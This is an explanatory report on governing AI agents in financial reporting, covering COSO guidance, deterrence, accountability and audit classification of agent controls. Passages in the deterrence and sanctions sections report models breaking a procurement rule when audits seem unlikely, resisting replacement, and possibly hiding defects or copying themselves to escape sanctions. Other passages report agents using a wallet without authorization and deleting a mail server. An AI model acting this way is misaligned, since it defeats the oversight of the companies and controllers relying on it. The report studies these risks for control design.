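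New versions of models arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, then its newest mid-size model, on September 29, 2025, according to Epoch AI. A year later, Khattab and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 5. An older model can stay on sale after its successor appears, but a company that wants to keep an agent for five years will probably have to replace the model several times.

The manufacturer can keep its instructions, reviewed notes and test cases when it changes models. The new model may still have different strengths and weaknesses from the old one, so it has to pass the same entrance test. The test cases may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the manufacturer can use them on every candidate and no vendor can withdraw them.

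Another option is an open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own computers for as long as it likes. Open models are no longer much worse at bookkeeping than closed ones. DualEntry found open models within a point of the best closed ones in August, and the open-weight Kimi K3 fully solved more of the crypto tasks than any other model. But the company would then have the familiar problem of retaining skilled people, in this case those who can run and secure the model.

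### Whether a competent supervisor is enough

In its 2026 application of principle 4, COSO places the duty of competence on people. It warns that "Assigning ownership without capability invites failure" and wants training to match each person's role. Most staff need to know what they may use AI for and when to raise a concern. Developers need to learn secure prompting and how to limit bias, and managers need to understand measures of a model's performance. COSO also suggests recruiting people who know AI into audit, compliance and risk roles.

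COSO addresses the agent's own ability in other parts of its guidance. Its advice on control activities includes testing an AI system before and after it goes live, and its advice on monitoring lists "competence" among the things to track. So COSO expects evidence that the agent can do the work, although it doesn't treat the agent as one of the people covered by principle 4.

In principle, a company might be able to skip that evidence if a reviewer catches enough of the agent's errors. If an agent gets 5 invoices in 100 wrong and the reviewer catches four of them, one error remains, the same number left by a clerk who makes one mistake in a hundred and has no reviewer.

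Supervision works best when the errors are easy to see. In the crypto tasks, the amounts were nearly always right but the account was often wrong, so a reviewer who knew the company's accounts could concentrate on checking the account names. Reading an account name takes much less time than preparing the entry. For this kind of mistake, competent supervision can reasonably replace much of the agent's own competence.

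Other mistakes are harder to catch. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 drafted financial models about 20 times as fast as human analysts. The drafts sometimes mixed valid results with made-up values that were hard to detect without detailed inspection. The agents also often replaced formulas with fixed numbers, so a financial model looked finished but couldn't be updated.

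Suppose an analyst needs ten hours for such a job and the agent needs half an hour. If a proper inspection takes six hours, the company still saves three and a half. A one-hour skim would save eight and a half hours but would probably miss the made-up values. The faster the agent works, the more a proper review looks like the bottleneck, and a busy finance department will be tempted to shorten it.

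*Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, an opinion piece from the accountancy body ICAEW, points out that 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 records still leaves ten wrong, in places nobody can predict. A reviewer who samples 300 of the records has about a 26% chance of seeing any of the ten. The sample would miss most of the errors even if it showed that the agent is generally reliable.

A supervisor also sees mainly what the agent presents. The law firm's reconciliation showed two matching zeros, and a reviewer given only that page would have had no reason to ask about attorneys' fees. The reviewer would have had to know what should have been there to catch the mistake, which takes nearly the same competence as doing the reconciliation. Supervision can make up for an agent's visible errors, but the company needs the entrance test to learn what kind of errors the agent makes.

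### Reviewers who no longer do the work

The manufacturer's supervisor coded freight bills for four years before being promoted and can spot one in the wrong account at a glance. The next supervisor may have spent those years clearing invoices the agent set aside as exceptions. That person will know unusual invoices well but will have seen few ordinary ones, and so may miss the agent's worst mistakes if they are in invoices it treated as ordinary.

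It is uncertain how fast accountants would lose this skill, but the company has reason to worry before they do. The training COSO describes under principle 4 is mostly about AI, and a course on secure prompting won't teach accountants which account freight belongs in. Principle 12 comes closer to covering this skill. There, COSO says that the people who perform controls must be able to identify and correct errors, and may need retraining.

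For one week each quarter, the manufacturer could have staff code a batch of invoices without seeing the agent's answers. This would give newer employees practice, add fresh cases to the entrance test, and keep staff able to do the work by hand if the agent has to be suspended. It would also cost money, and a finance director who bought the agent to save on clerks may see the week as waste.

The company can also test its reviewers by planting known errors in their queue and removing any they miss. Suppose it assumes that they catch 80% of the agent's mistakes, but they find only 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If that rate is typical and the agent gets 5 invoices in 100 wrong, two errors per hundred invoices reach the ledger, twice as many as the company thought.

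## Accountability when the agent cannot be punished

Someone must be accountable when a wrong entry gets past the reviewer. Under principle 5, COSO's 2026 guidance places that accountability on employees. It recommends penalties for misuse and negligent oversight, and performance objectives tied to the results of generative AI. It also lists performance reviews, targeted retraining and escalation for repeated violations as ways to hold employees accountable.

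COSO's suggested objectives include adoption rates as well as accuracy, safety, compliance and whether users follow the controls. These objectives can conflict. A manager can raise adoption within a month by giving the agent more invoices, but a wrong entry may take a year to surface. A company that pays bonuses for both adoption and accuracy should probably hold back the adoption bonus until it knows how accurate the entries were.

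### The deterrence calculation

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of deterrence in 1968. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) summarizes his argument that rational people comply with a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking it. The condition is *p* × *S* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* the sanction and *G* the gain.

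Suppose the clerk could steal $50,000 by inventing a supplier, with a 20% chance of being caught and losing $600,000 in career earnings and penalties. The expected cost is 0.20 × $600,000, or $120,000, which is more than the clerk would gain. The theft becomes profitable on average only if the chance of detection falls below about 8.3%. A clerk about to retire, with only $200,000 to lose, needs closer watching because that threshold rises to 25%.

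The sanction *S* is zero for an agent, so even detecting every breach in the logs wouldn't deter it. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this "sanction incapacity" and notes that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an actor without legal personhood.

*G* is also zero, since the agent has no use for $50,000, and this is an advantage when someone offers it a personal benefit. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) had models play a senior associate at an audit firm. Each model estimated an account balance, and then someone told it, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. In some versions, the firm's partner or the client's chief financial officer also hinted at a career benefit. Such a hint might tempt human auditors, but it made the models revise their estimates less, and they named it as a threat to independence.

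The models were easier to influence through disagreement alone. They changed their estimates when a partner, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm disagreed, though most did not when the client disagreed. An agent at the manufacturer might therefore resist a bribe but still lower a reserve because a controller says, without evidence, that it looks too high.

### Threats and tips in the prompt

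A company can still write a threat into an agent's instructions, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models, using 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Each model was asked each question 25 times under each of nine prompts. The prompts included a neutral one, threats to punch the model, report it to HR or shut it down, and offers of $1,000 or $1 trillion.

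The threats and tips made no meaningful difference overall. One exception was a story about a mother's cancer treatment and a $1 billion reward, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost ten percentage points. An email threatening a shutdown lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of the question. Results on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, but nobody could predict whether the result on a given question would rise or fall.

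Later work on tips had similar results. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) offered 23 newer models pay for each correct answer on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles, and found no detectable effect. It didn't test threats. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a threat of punishment raised one small model's stated motivation from about 81 to 86, but its performance score fell from 5.11 to 4.99. A 2025 preprint, *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models*, claims instead that threats can improve output, but it covers only three models and acknowledges that its design can't establish the cause.

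These tests mostly measure accuracy, but principle 5 also covers misconduct. Okamoto and colleagues tested something closer to misconduct by having twelve models act as a purchasing assistant under a state rule that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%.

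Gemini behaved as though it had done Becker's calculation on behalf of the company, which would pay the fine. Five of the twelve models complied every time even when the fine was small, so not all agents behave this way. But a finance director who writes the penalty for breaking a rule into the prompt may give the agent a reason to break it. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving such figures out of the prompt for models that react this way.

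News of a punishment elsewhere had the opposite effect. When the rule was worded neutrally and enforcement was weak, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. COSO's advice to publicize penalties may therefore work on some agents too, as long as the news is in the prompt. A deadline had a stronger effect than either. Under the same weak enforcement, marking a request as urgent cut every model's compliance to 9% or less, which matters for accounting because every year-end close has a deadline. The models were mostly open-weight and were making recommendations in a simulated chat, so the exact rates may not carry over to an accounting system.

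One possible remedy is to give agents something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties could influence goal-directed agents if the law identified each one and placed it in a legal entity. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent facing a sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) adds that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects to keep its authority. In some tests, models that were told they would be replaced misbehaved to prevent it.

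### The officer who signs for the agent's entries

If the agent can't bear the consequences, they fall on the people and companies around it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent proposes 1,200 journal entries at year-end. Because customers' claims seem to have fallen, one entry cuts the warranty reserve by $2 million, raising pre-tax profit by the same amount. But the service department had moved new claims to a system the agent couldn't read. The controller approves the entry, and the chief financial officer certifies the annual report under section 302. Six months later the company has to restate its accounts.

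| Party | Part in the error | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Proposed the entry | Nothing, though the company can withdraw its access |
| Controller, as control owner | Approved the entry and decided what reviewers would see | Bonus, promotion, job, perhaps a professional license |
| Chief financial officer | Certified the report and the evaluation of controls | Job, reputation and bonus; liberty if the certification was knowingly false |
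| Company | Issued the accounts | The cost of the restatement, fines, lawsuits and investors' trust |
| Vendor | Supplied the agent | A customer, some reputation, and whatever the contract makes it pay |

The officer certifies that, to their knowledge, the statements fairly present the company's condition. Sampath (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the Number* that this knowledge used to rest on a chain of people who could each explain their judgment. In the warranty case, the controller can explain why falling claims justified a smaller reserve, but nobody can explain why the agent didn't check whether it had all the claims.

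The heaviest penalties deter officers from lying, so they don't fit well when an agent puts a false number in the accounts and nobody has lied. Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides for up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false report, and section 304 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer repay bonuses and profits from selling company shares after a restatement caused by misconduct. A chief financial officer who honestly believed the reserve was correct has committed no crime, and an agent's mistake may not count as misconduct.

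But the officer also certifies an evaluation of the company's controls, and can't blame the agent if that evaluation is careless. The chief financial officer should have asked which records the agent could access and who would notice if one went missing. The threat of sanctions can make an officer more careful about such questions, but not about each of 1,200 entries.

Sampath, who works on finance systems at a Big Four consulting firm, describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every threshold but were based on wrong data, so the client overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. He says that an officer asked why they certified those numbers would honestly have to answer that the control had checked the rule rather than the data. He adds that when auditors ask who monitors the tool that proposes entries, finance often points to IT, and IT points to the vendor. He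 wants finance to set the thresholds and decide what a reviewer must see. His article is an opinion piece with no data on how often this happens.

### A company answers for its chatbot

A company can't shift the blame to its software either. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website, which suggested that customers could claim the airline's bereavement fare after booking. The airline's staff later said they couldn't. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but it still refused the refund.

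Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed $880. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal awarded $812.02. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* explains that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave false information, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) recounts that the tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

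A small Canadian consumer case is a clear example of a company paying for its software's output, though it doesn't bind American courts and wasn't about financial statements. The award was too small to make an airline test its chatbot more carefully unless many other customers bring claims. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that blaming an AI system can reduce the victim's compensation, because someone has to absorb the system's share of fault and that may be the victim.

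### A quarter of a million dollars in tokens

In a February 2026 incident, an agent controlled money directly. ForkLog reports that Nick Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent. Two days later, a user on X asked the agent for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, and it sent more than 50 million of the tokens, worth roughly $250,000 at the time.

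The accounts come mainly from crypto publications and small news sites that relied on social media posts and blockchain records. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, repeats a report that originated with the crypto news site The Block. The transfer seems well established, but its cause doesn't. *Пользователь соцсетей попросил деньги у нейросети и получил $250 тысяч*, from the Kyrgyz site 24.KG, says the agent probably misread the number of tokens by a factor of a thousand. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's memory of its holdings.

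The owner's side bore the entire loss. It was smaller than the headlines suggest because the token's creators had assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet, so Pash lost a windfall rather than his own deposit. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for only about $40,000, according to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*.

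After its mistaken payment, Lobstar Wilde posted that "this is the hardest I have ever laughed" and went on giving away tokens. A clerk who made the same mistake would be terrified, and would probably check the number of zeros on every payment for years. Fear of punishment makes people careful as well as honest. Without that fear, something else had to prevent careless mistakes by Lobstar Wilde. After the incident, however, Pash advised giving agents no guardrails.

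### What can stand in for the sanction

A spending cap is the obvious remedy. If the wallet's software had blocked any transfer worth more than $500, the request for $320 could have gone through and the tokens would have stayed in the wallet. The cap has to be in dollars, because the agent may have been wrong about the number of tokens. It also has to limit the running total, since 200 payments of $10,000 add up to $2 million. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes charging each action against a reserve that shrinks as the agent uses its authority.

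A cap protects only the accounts it covers. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model made unauthorized use of a wallet of nearly worthless test tokens to pay for testing an app. Caps on payments also don't limit journal entries. The warranty entry moved no cash, so the manufacturer would need a separate limit on how much an agent's entries may change profit.

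Revoking permissions can limit the damage once someone notices a problem. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends pausing or revoking an agent's authority after a severe anomaly. If the agent posts 400 entries an hour and the alarm takes three hours, someone still has 1,200 entries to check.

Retraining is the closest equivalent to coaching a clerk. The manufacturer usually can't retrain a vendor's model, though, so it changes the instructions or gives the agent better data instead. Connecting the agent to the new claims system would fix the warranty error, but it wouldn't make the agent more cautious the next time a department moves its records.

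Incentives for the agent's owner restore a real sanction, but under Becker's condition it deters only if its expected cost exceeds the gain from misconduct. Suppose the owner is a controller who would earn a $30,000 bonus by cutting the review of the agent's entries. There is a 10% chance that a serious error will surface and be traced to the cut, costing the controller $200,000 in pay and prospects. The expected cost is $20,000, so the controller still gains by cutting the review. If the company samples entries regularly and doubles the chance of detection, the expected cost rises to $40,000, which exceeds the bonus. The agent's logs can help deter the owner by making errors easier to trace, even though they don't deter the agent.

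Contracts can move some of the cost to the vendor. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that some AI suppliers already promise to indemnify customers against certain losses. Microsoft's 2023 promise concerns copyright claims, so it wouldn't cover losses from a wrong reserve. Suppose the warranty restatement costs $2 million and the vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees of $60,000. The vendor would pay 3% of the loss, so its incentive to improve the agent would be weak.

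Insurance covers losses rather than deterring them, but insurers can question a company before covering it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests asking whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and whether the staff responsible can explain its safeguards. A company that can't answer might pay more or go without cover. That would give its managers a reason to find out, though none of these arrangements can compensate a controller for a lost career.

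### Blame without control

Naming an owner can also mean choosing a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at another person's request, without the owner's knowledge. The owner could have restricted the agent's access beforehand but had no chance to refuse the request.

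The controller at the manufacturer could easily end up in the nurse's position. The vendor designed the agent, IT connected it to the company's records, and the chief financial officer set the date for closing the books. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that a company can hold someone accountable for a process they can't redesign. Punishing the controller when such a process fails would satisfy the demand for accountability, but it wouldn't make the next close any safer.

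The best reply is that the authority COSO wants owners to have must include the power to stop the agent, even when the vendor controls the model. For that power to be useful, the controller must be able to suspend the agent even in the last week of December, without first asking the chief financial officer and without losing a bonus if the books close late as a result.

This power also limits what the owner can fairly be blamed for. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and proposes holding the people who configure an agent strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. Strict liability would be more appropriate for the company than for the controller, because the company sets the budget and can insure itself. COSO's standard of negligent oversight is fairer to individuals. *Delegation Rights* (2026) offers a similar principle for dividing liability among companies,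 assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

On that principle, the controller should answer for the warranty entry if they knew that claims had moved to a new system and let the agent carry on. If the controller had asked to suspend the agent and the chief financial officer had refused because the close was running late, the chief financial officer should answer for it.

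## Whether an invoice-matching agent is an automated or a manual control

Controllers usually catch bad invoices through three-way matching. The company compares the purchase order, which records what it agreed to buy and at what price, with the warehouse's goods receipt and the supplier's invoice. Suppose the hypothetical manufacturer orders 100 valves at $40 each, the warehouse records 90, and the supplier bills for 100. The invoice is for $4,000, but the goods received are worth $3,600, so someone has to find out what happened to the other ten valves.

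In three-way matching, a clerk can compare the invoice with the purchase order and receiving record, which is a manual control, or the accounting system can compare the numbers and block any invoice outside a set tolerance, which is an automated control. KPMG's 2026 paper on agents uses three-way matching as its example of an agent's task. The agent is software, but it does much of what the clerk did. It handles documents in several formats and follows business rules given to it as instructions.

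### What the label changes

The label matters because the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk, and so to need less evidence, if the IT general controls around it work. To test the system's tolerance check, the auditor can confirm that it blocks a bad invoice and then concentrate on who can change the tolerance. To test the clerk's matching, the auditor considers the clerk's authority and competence and redoes a selection of the matches.

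Neither the approach for automated controls nor the one for manual controls is enough for an agent. General controls can show that nobody has tampered with the agent, but even then it can make a bad decision. Its competence is hard to assess because it has no training record or career to examine.

Under paragraph .47 of AS 2201, the risk associated with a control depends on several factors, including whether it is automated and "the significance of the judgments that must be made" in operating it. An automated control that involves a lot of judgment could therefore carry more risk than a simple manual one. The auditor first has to find the step that would stop a wrong invoice, since the agent may perform that step or only prepare for it.

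### A clerk who repeats the agent's match

In the most cautious design, the agent suggests which order and receipt belong to an invoice. The clerk then opens all three documents and compares them again before posting. The control is manual because it consists of the clerk's comparison. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) takes this view of any AI output that a person reviews or re-performs before the next step. It likens this to a manager reviewing a preparer's work.

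The control is most likely to fail because the clerk stops comparing the documents. Suppose the agent proposes 300 matches a day and a proper comparison takes four minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours. A clerk working eight hours can check 120, and will either glance at the other 180 or fall behind. The company's documentation would still describe a manual control, but 60% of the invoices would depend on the agent.

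A sign-off looks the same whether or not the clerk opened the receipt. The PCAOB ranks tests of controls by how much evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. The auditor should therefore redo some of the matches. A log showing 40 approvals in five minutes, or a year without a rejection, would also suggest that the clerk wasn't checking the matches. The auditor should also ask about invoices for which the agent never proposed a match, because those never reach the clerk's queue.

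### A fixed rule that decides what to post

In another design, the agent only reads the supplier's invoice and turns it into data. Ordinary code compares the data with the order and the receipt, and posts the invoice if they agree within the tolerance. The rule is the control and the accounting system performs it, so the control is automated. KPMG's 2024 guide gives a similar example of an automated control, in which a bot completes a bank reconciliation by itself if the difference is within a set threshold. Larger differences go to a staff accountant, whose work the cash manager reviews.

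The weak point is the data the agent gives the rule. The rule catches many misreadings, such as $40,000 instead of $4,000, but it can't catch one that makes the documents agree. Suppose all 100 valves have arrived and the invoice adds $300 for freight. The company has agreed to pay the freight, but the purchase order doesn't list it. The agent, which can see the order, leaves out the freight line. The remaining numbers agree, so the rule posts $4,000 when the company owes $4,300.

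Three-way matching works because the purchasing department, the warehouse and the supplier each produce a document independently. An agent that uses one document to interpret another weakens that independence. The manufacturer could prevent this by not showing the order to the agent that reads the invoice.

As for any automated control, the auditor would want the rule's settings and change history, but also a comparison of the agent's data with the original invoices. COSO suggests measuring the accuracy of each field by type of template, sending low-confidence fields to a person, and having two people review a new template before the company uses it. In one of its examples, a tool recorded "no discount" when a vendor's new contract template used unfamiliar wording.

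### An agent that settles discrepancies itself

The agent can also decide what to do when the documents disagree. Given an invoice for 100 valves and a receipt for 90, it might search the company's messages, find a note that ten valves came on a later truck, and post the full $4,000. If the note was about another order, the recorded liability is $400 too high. Nothing else checks the entry, so the agent's decision is the control.

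This design is likely to fail because the agent accepts an explanation that is plausible but wrong. The agent may also accept the same kind of explanation for every similar invoice, whereas two clerks might disagree about it.

The auditor would want to redo some of the agent's decisions from the original documents, especially those where it posted despite a mismatch. In *AI for ICFR*, Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026) of the accounting firm Crowe list other evidence for agents that people supervise by exception, including exception logs, records of how the company governs its thresholds, the history of adjustments, and proof that people dealt with alerts promptly. These records mostly show how well the company supervises the agent, so the auditor would still need to test individual postings.

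KPMG describes a workflow close to this design. Agents match documents, research discrepancies and write to vendors, but the workflow then sends the resolved issue for final approval.

### What COSO means by relying on AI

Under COSO's 2026 guidance, how much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI, not on whether the control is labeled automated or manual. COSO says a company relies on an AI system when management uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

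COSO gives two examples. In one, a manager relies on the AI by approving entries after looking only at its matches. In the other, a control owner does not rely on the AI, because they repeat the matching "on all or a sample of items" and document the review.

Classifying a control as automated or manual doesn't show how much the company relies on AI. If a person approves an entry based only on the AI's output, the control is classified as manual, but the company is relying on the AI. The fixed posting rule is an automated control, but the company relies on the agent for the data the rule compares. The company relies more on an agent that posts entries alone than on the AI in COSO's example, where a person approves the entry.

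A company that relies on AI should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show how the control was designed and operated. COSO says the evidence expected may be "proportionately lower" when the company does not rely on AI.

COSO's mention of a sample is hard to defend. If the clerk redoes 30 of the day's 300 matches, the other 270 still depend on the agent. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from another accounting firm, attributes to COSO a definition in which reliance depends on whether management has "sufficiently" re-performed or independently validated the work. COSO's own definition doesn't contain that word, but it raises the question of how large a sample would be enough.

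### Whether the agent's confidence means anything

COSO's reconciliation agent posts an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold. Unlike the fixed rule above, which compares the invoice with the order, this test compares the agent's assessment of its own work with a threshold. General controls could prove that the threshold stayed at 95% all year, but not how often matches made with 95% confidence were correct.

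A confidence score is well calibrated if about 95% of the matches scored at 95% are correct. COSO warns that generative AI can be "confidently wrong" but gives no figures on calibration, so the manufacturer would have to measure it on its own invoices. It should also find out whether separate software calculates the score by comparing fields or the model simply writes "97% confident" as part of its generated text.

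Suppose the manufacturer runs 2,000 old invoices through the agent and an accountant checks every match.

| Agent's confidence | Invoices | Correct matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 1,200 | 1,176 | 98% |
| 95% to 98% | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| Below 95% | 300 | 210 | 70% |

With a threshold of 95%, the agent would post 1,700 invoices and get 64 wrong. If its confidence were well calibrated, it would get at most about 37 wrong. Raising the threshold to 99% would cut the errors to 24, but people would have to handle 800 invoices instead of 300.

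A badly calibrated score can still be useful. If the manufacturer knows that the agent is right 98% of the time when it reports "99%", it can set the threshold accordingly. This works as long as higher scores go with fewer errors and the relationship between scores and errors stays stable. A new version of the model could change that relationship, so the manufacturer would have to measure it again.

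The average also doesn't measure the size of the errors. If most of the 24 wrong matches involve construction bills, the amount of money affected could be far more than 2% of the total. A forged invoice could also score very high if the forger copied the details from a real order. The score measures how well the documents agree, which is no evidence that the supplier sent the invoice.

COSO lists the risk of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much. If the finance director lowers the threshold from 99% to 95% to speed up the December close, a batch like the one in the table would have 500 more automatic postings, 40 of them wrong. COSO suggests tracking how often people reverse or override the agent's work, and periodically redoing reconciliations by hand. A rise in reversals might show that the threshold is too low, but reversals reflect only the errors that someone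 finds.

### What auditors must do and what firms advise

AS 2201 requires the auditor to obtain evidence that matches the risk, but paragraph .47 doesn't specify whether an agent is an automated or a manual control. The PCAOB amended other auditing standards in 2024 to deal with technology-assisted analysis. According to the Federal Register (2024), those amendments don't address specific matters relating to AI, and they concern the auditor's procedures rather than the client's controls.

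The accounting firms' publications are advice that neither companies nor other auditors have to follow. Many of these firms sell services related to AI controls. Their advice still matters because it gives clients an idea of what an auditor may ask for.

KPMG gives the most explicit classifications, but they don't all favor the same answer. Its 2024 guide says that companies may use more manual controls for probabilistic AI because its output needs more human review. In one example, however, KPMG assigns an automated control to a step in which a machine learning tool identifies which variances in royalty statements need investigation. The tool learns this from past data and people's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People don't follow up on variances that the tool classifies as explained. An invoice-matching agent might similarly conclude that the ten missing valves came on a later truck.

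The guide is more cautious about generative AI. In its example, the AI drafts a disclosure about property and equipment, a staff accountant independently verifies it, and the accounting manager reviews it as before. KPMG's 2026 paper refers readers to this guide for control considerations but doesn't label agents automated or manual.

Crowe classifies AI by the role people play. If a person approves each output before use, Elggren and colleagues treat human review as the primary control. If people step in only for exceptions, the automated process becomes part of the control's design and may need IT general controls. They say companies don't yet use such agents widely in finance because it is harder to establish who owns and governs them.

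BDO doesn't choose a label either, but says general controls become significantly more important when a company relies on AI. These controls may have to cover the model, the data that feeds it and the software that directs it. BDO also wants auditors to check whether access reviews include agents. A review designed for staff accounts could easily miss an agent that connects directly to the accounting system.

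Deloitte and PwC don't say whether an agent is an automated or a manual control. Deloitte recommends matching human involvement to the risk of each use and agreeing early with auditors on what evidence will be enough. PwC's *Responsible AI in finance* says that probabilistic tools call for structured review led by people, which is closer to manual control. But another PwC paper, *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), recommends continuous monitoring with limits on acceptable variation. It argues that periodic testing suits traditional controls because they behave consistently, whereas an agent can act differently when its inputs or context change.

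KPMG and Crowe therefore agree on how to classify a control in which a clerk rechecks every match, but none of the firms clearly classifies a language-model agent that settles discrepancies and posts on its own. A company planning such an agent should follow Deloitte's advice and ask its auditor first.

### Automated, manual or something else

The argument for treating the deciding agent as an automated control is that it is software. The company can record its version, restrict its permissions and log its actions, and it doesn't get tired at year-end. KPMG's royalty example is a precedent. But an automated control is expected to be lower risk only if general controls are effective, and many companies may not yet have effective general controls over agents. *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice* (Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner) cites a figure that only 21% of organizations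 have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Even perfect general controls wouldn't show that the agent was right about the later truck.

Treating the agent as manual would make the auditor examine individual decisions, where the risk lies. But tests of manual controls also depend on the performer's competence, which the auditor assesses partly by asking the performer questions. Clerks' mistakes also tend to vary, while an agent can repeat one mistake on every similar invoice once someone changes its prompt. An auditor who tested only the agent's decisions might never check who could make that change.

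A third category would combine the two sets of tests. The auditor would examine controls over the model, prompt and permissions, redo decisions from different parts of the year, and check how the company validated any confidence threshold. Existing advice contains much of this. Uniqus Consultech's paper says that a company's Sarbanes-Oxley program should cover how it qualifies, monitors, changes and retires an agent, with evidence like that for any other control. The outcome tests that FEI Daily describes would also fit, though neither source proposes a formal third category.

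The auditor can already combine these tests, because AS 2201 allows different mixes of procedures for an individual control, so a separate category is unnecessary. Applying one to every agent would also be a mistake, because controls in which a clerk rechecks each match or the agent follows a fixed rule would then be subject to tests meant for a different design. But a common set of tests for agents that make decisions alone would help, since otherwise one audit firm might accept evidence that another rejects.

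The manufacturer could also avoid the problem by not letting the agent make the final decision. A fixed rule could post the 9,500 of its 10,000 December invoices that match. The agent would gather the documents for the 500 exceptions, and a clerk would decide what to do with each one. If this cuts the clerk's time from half an hour to ten minutes per exception, the work takes about 83 hours instead of 250. The company would have an automated control over the matching invoices and a manual control over the exceptions, and the auditor would know how to test both.

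## Testing once and relying on it when outputs vary

A fixed matching rule takes little work to audit. Suppose the manufacturer's accounting system blocks any invoice that exceeds its purchase order by more than 2%. The auditor enters one invoice that is 1% too high, which should post, and one that is 3% too high, which should be blocked. If both come out right and the IT general controls are effective, the auditor can stop testing. Auditors call this a test of one because it uses a single transaction of each type. It is enough because the same code checks every invoice in the same way.

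An agent may code the same freight bill to different accounts on two attempts. Even if it always codes that bill correctly, it might miscode another supplier's bill because the layout is different. A single test can't rule out either problem.

### Why one invoice can get two answers

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. For each token it writes, the model gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the output should therefore be the same every time.

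In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

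The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that slight change can decide which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

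The order of the additions changes because a vendor's server processes many customers' requests together in batches. The software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. The manufacturer's invoice could therefore get a different answer at noon than at midnight because other companies were sending more or fewer requests.

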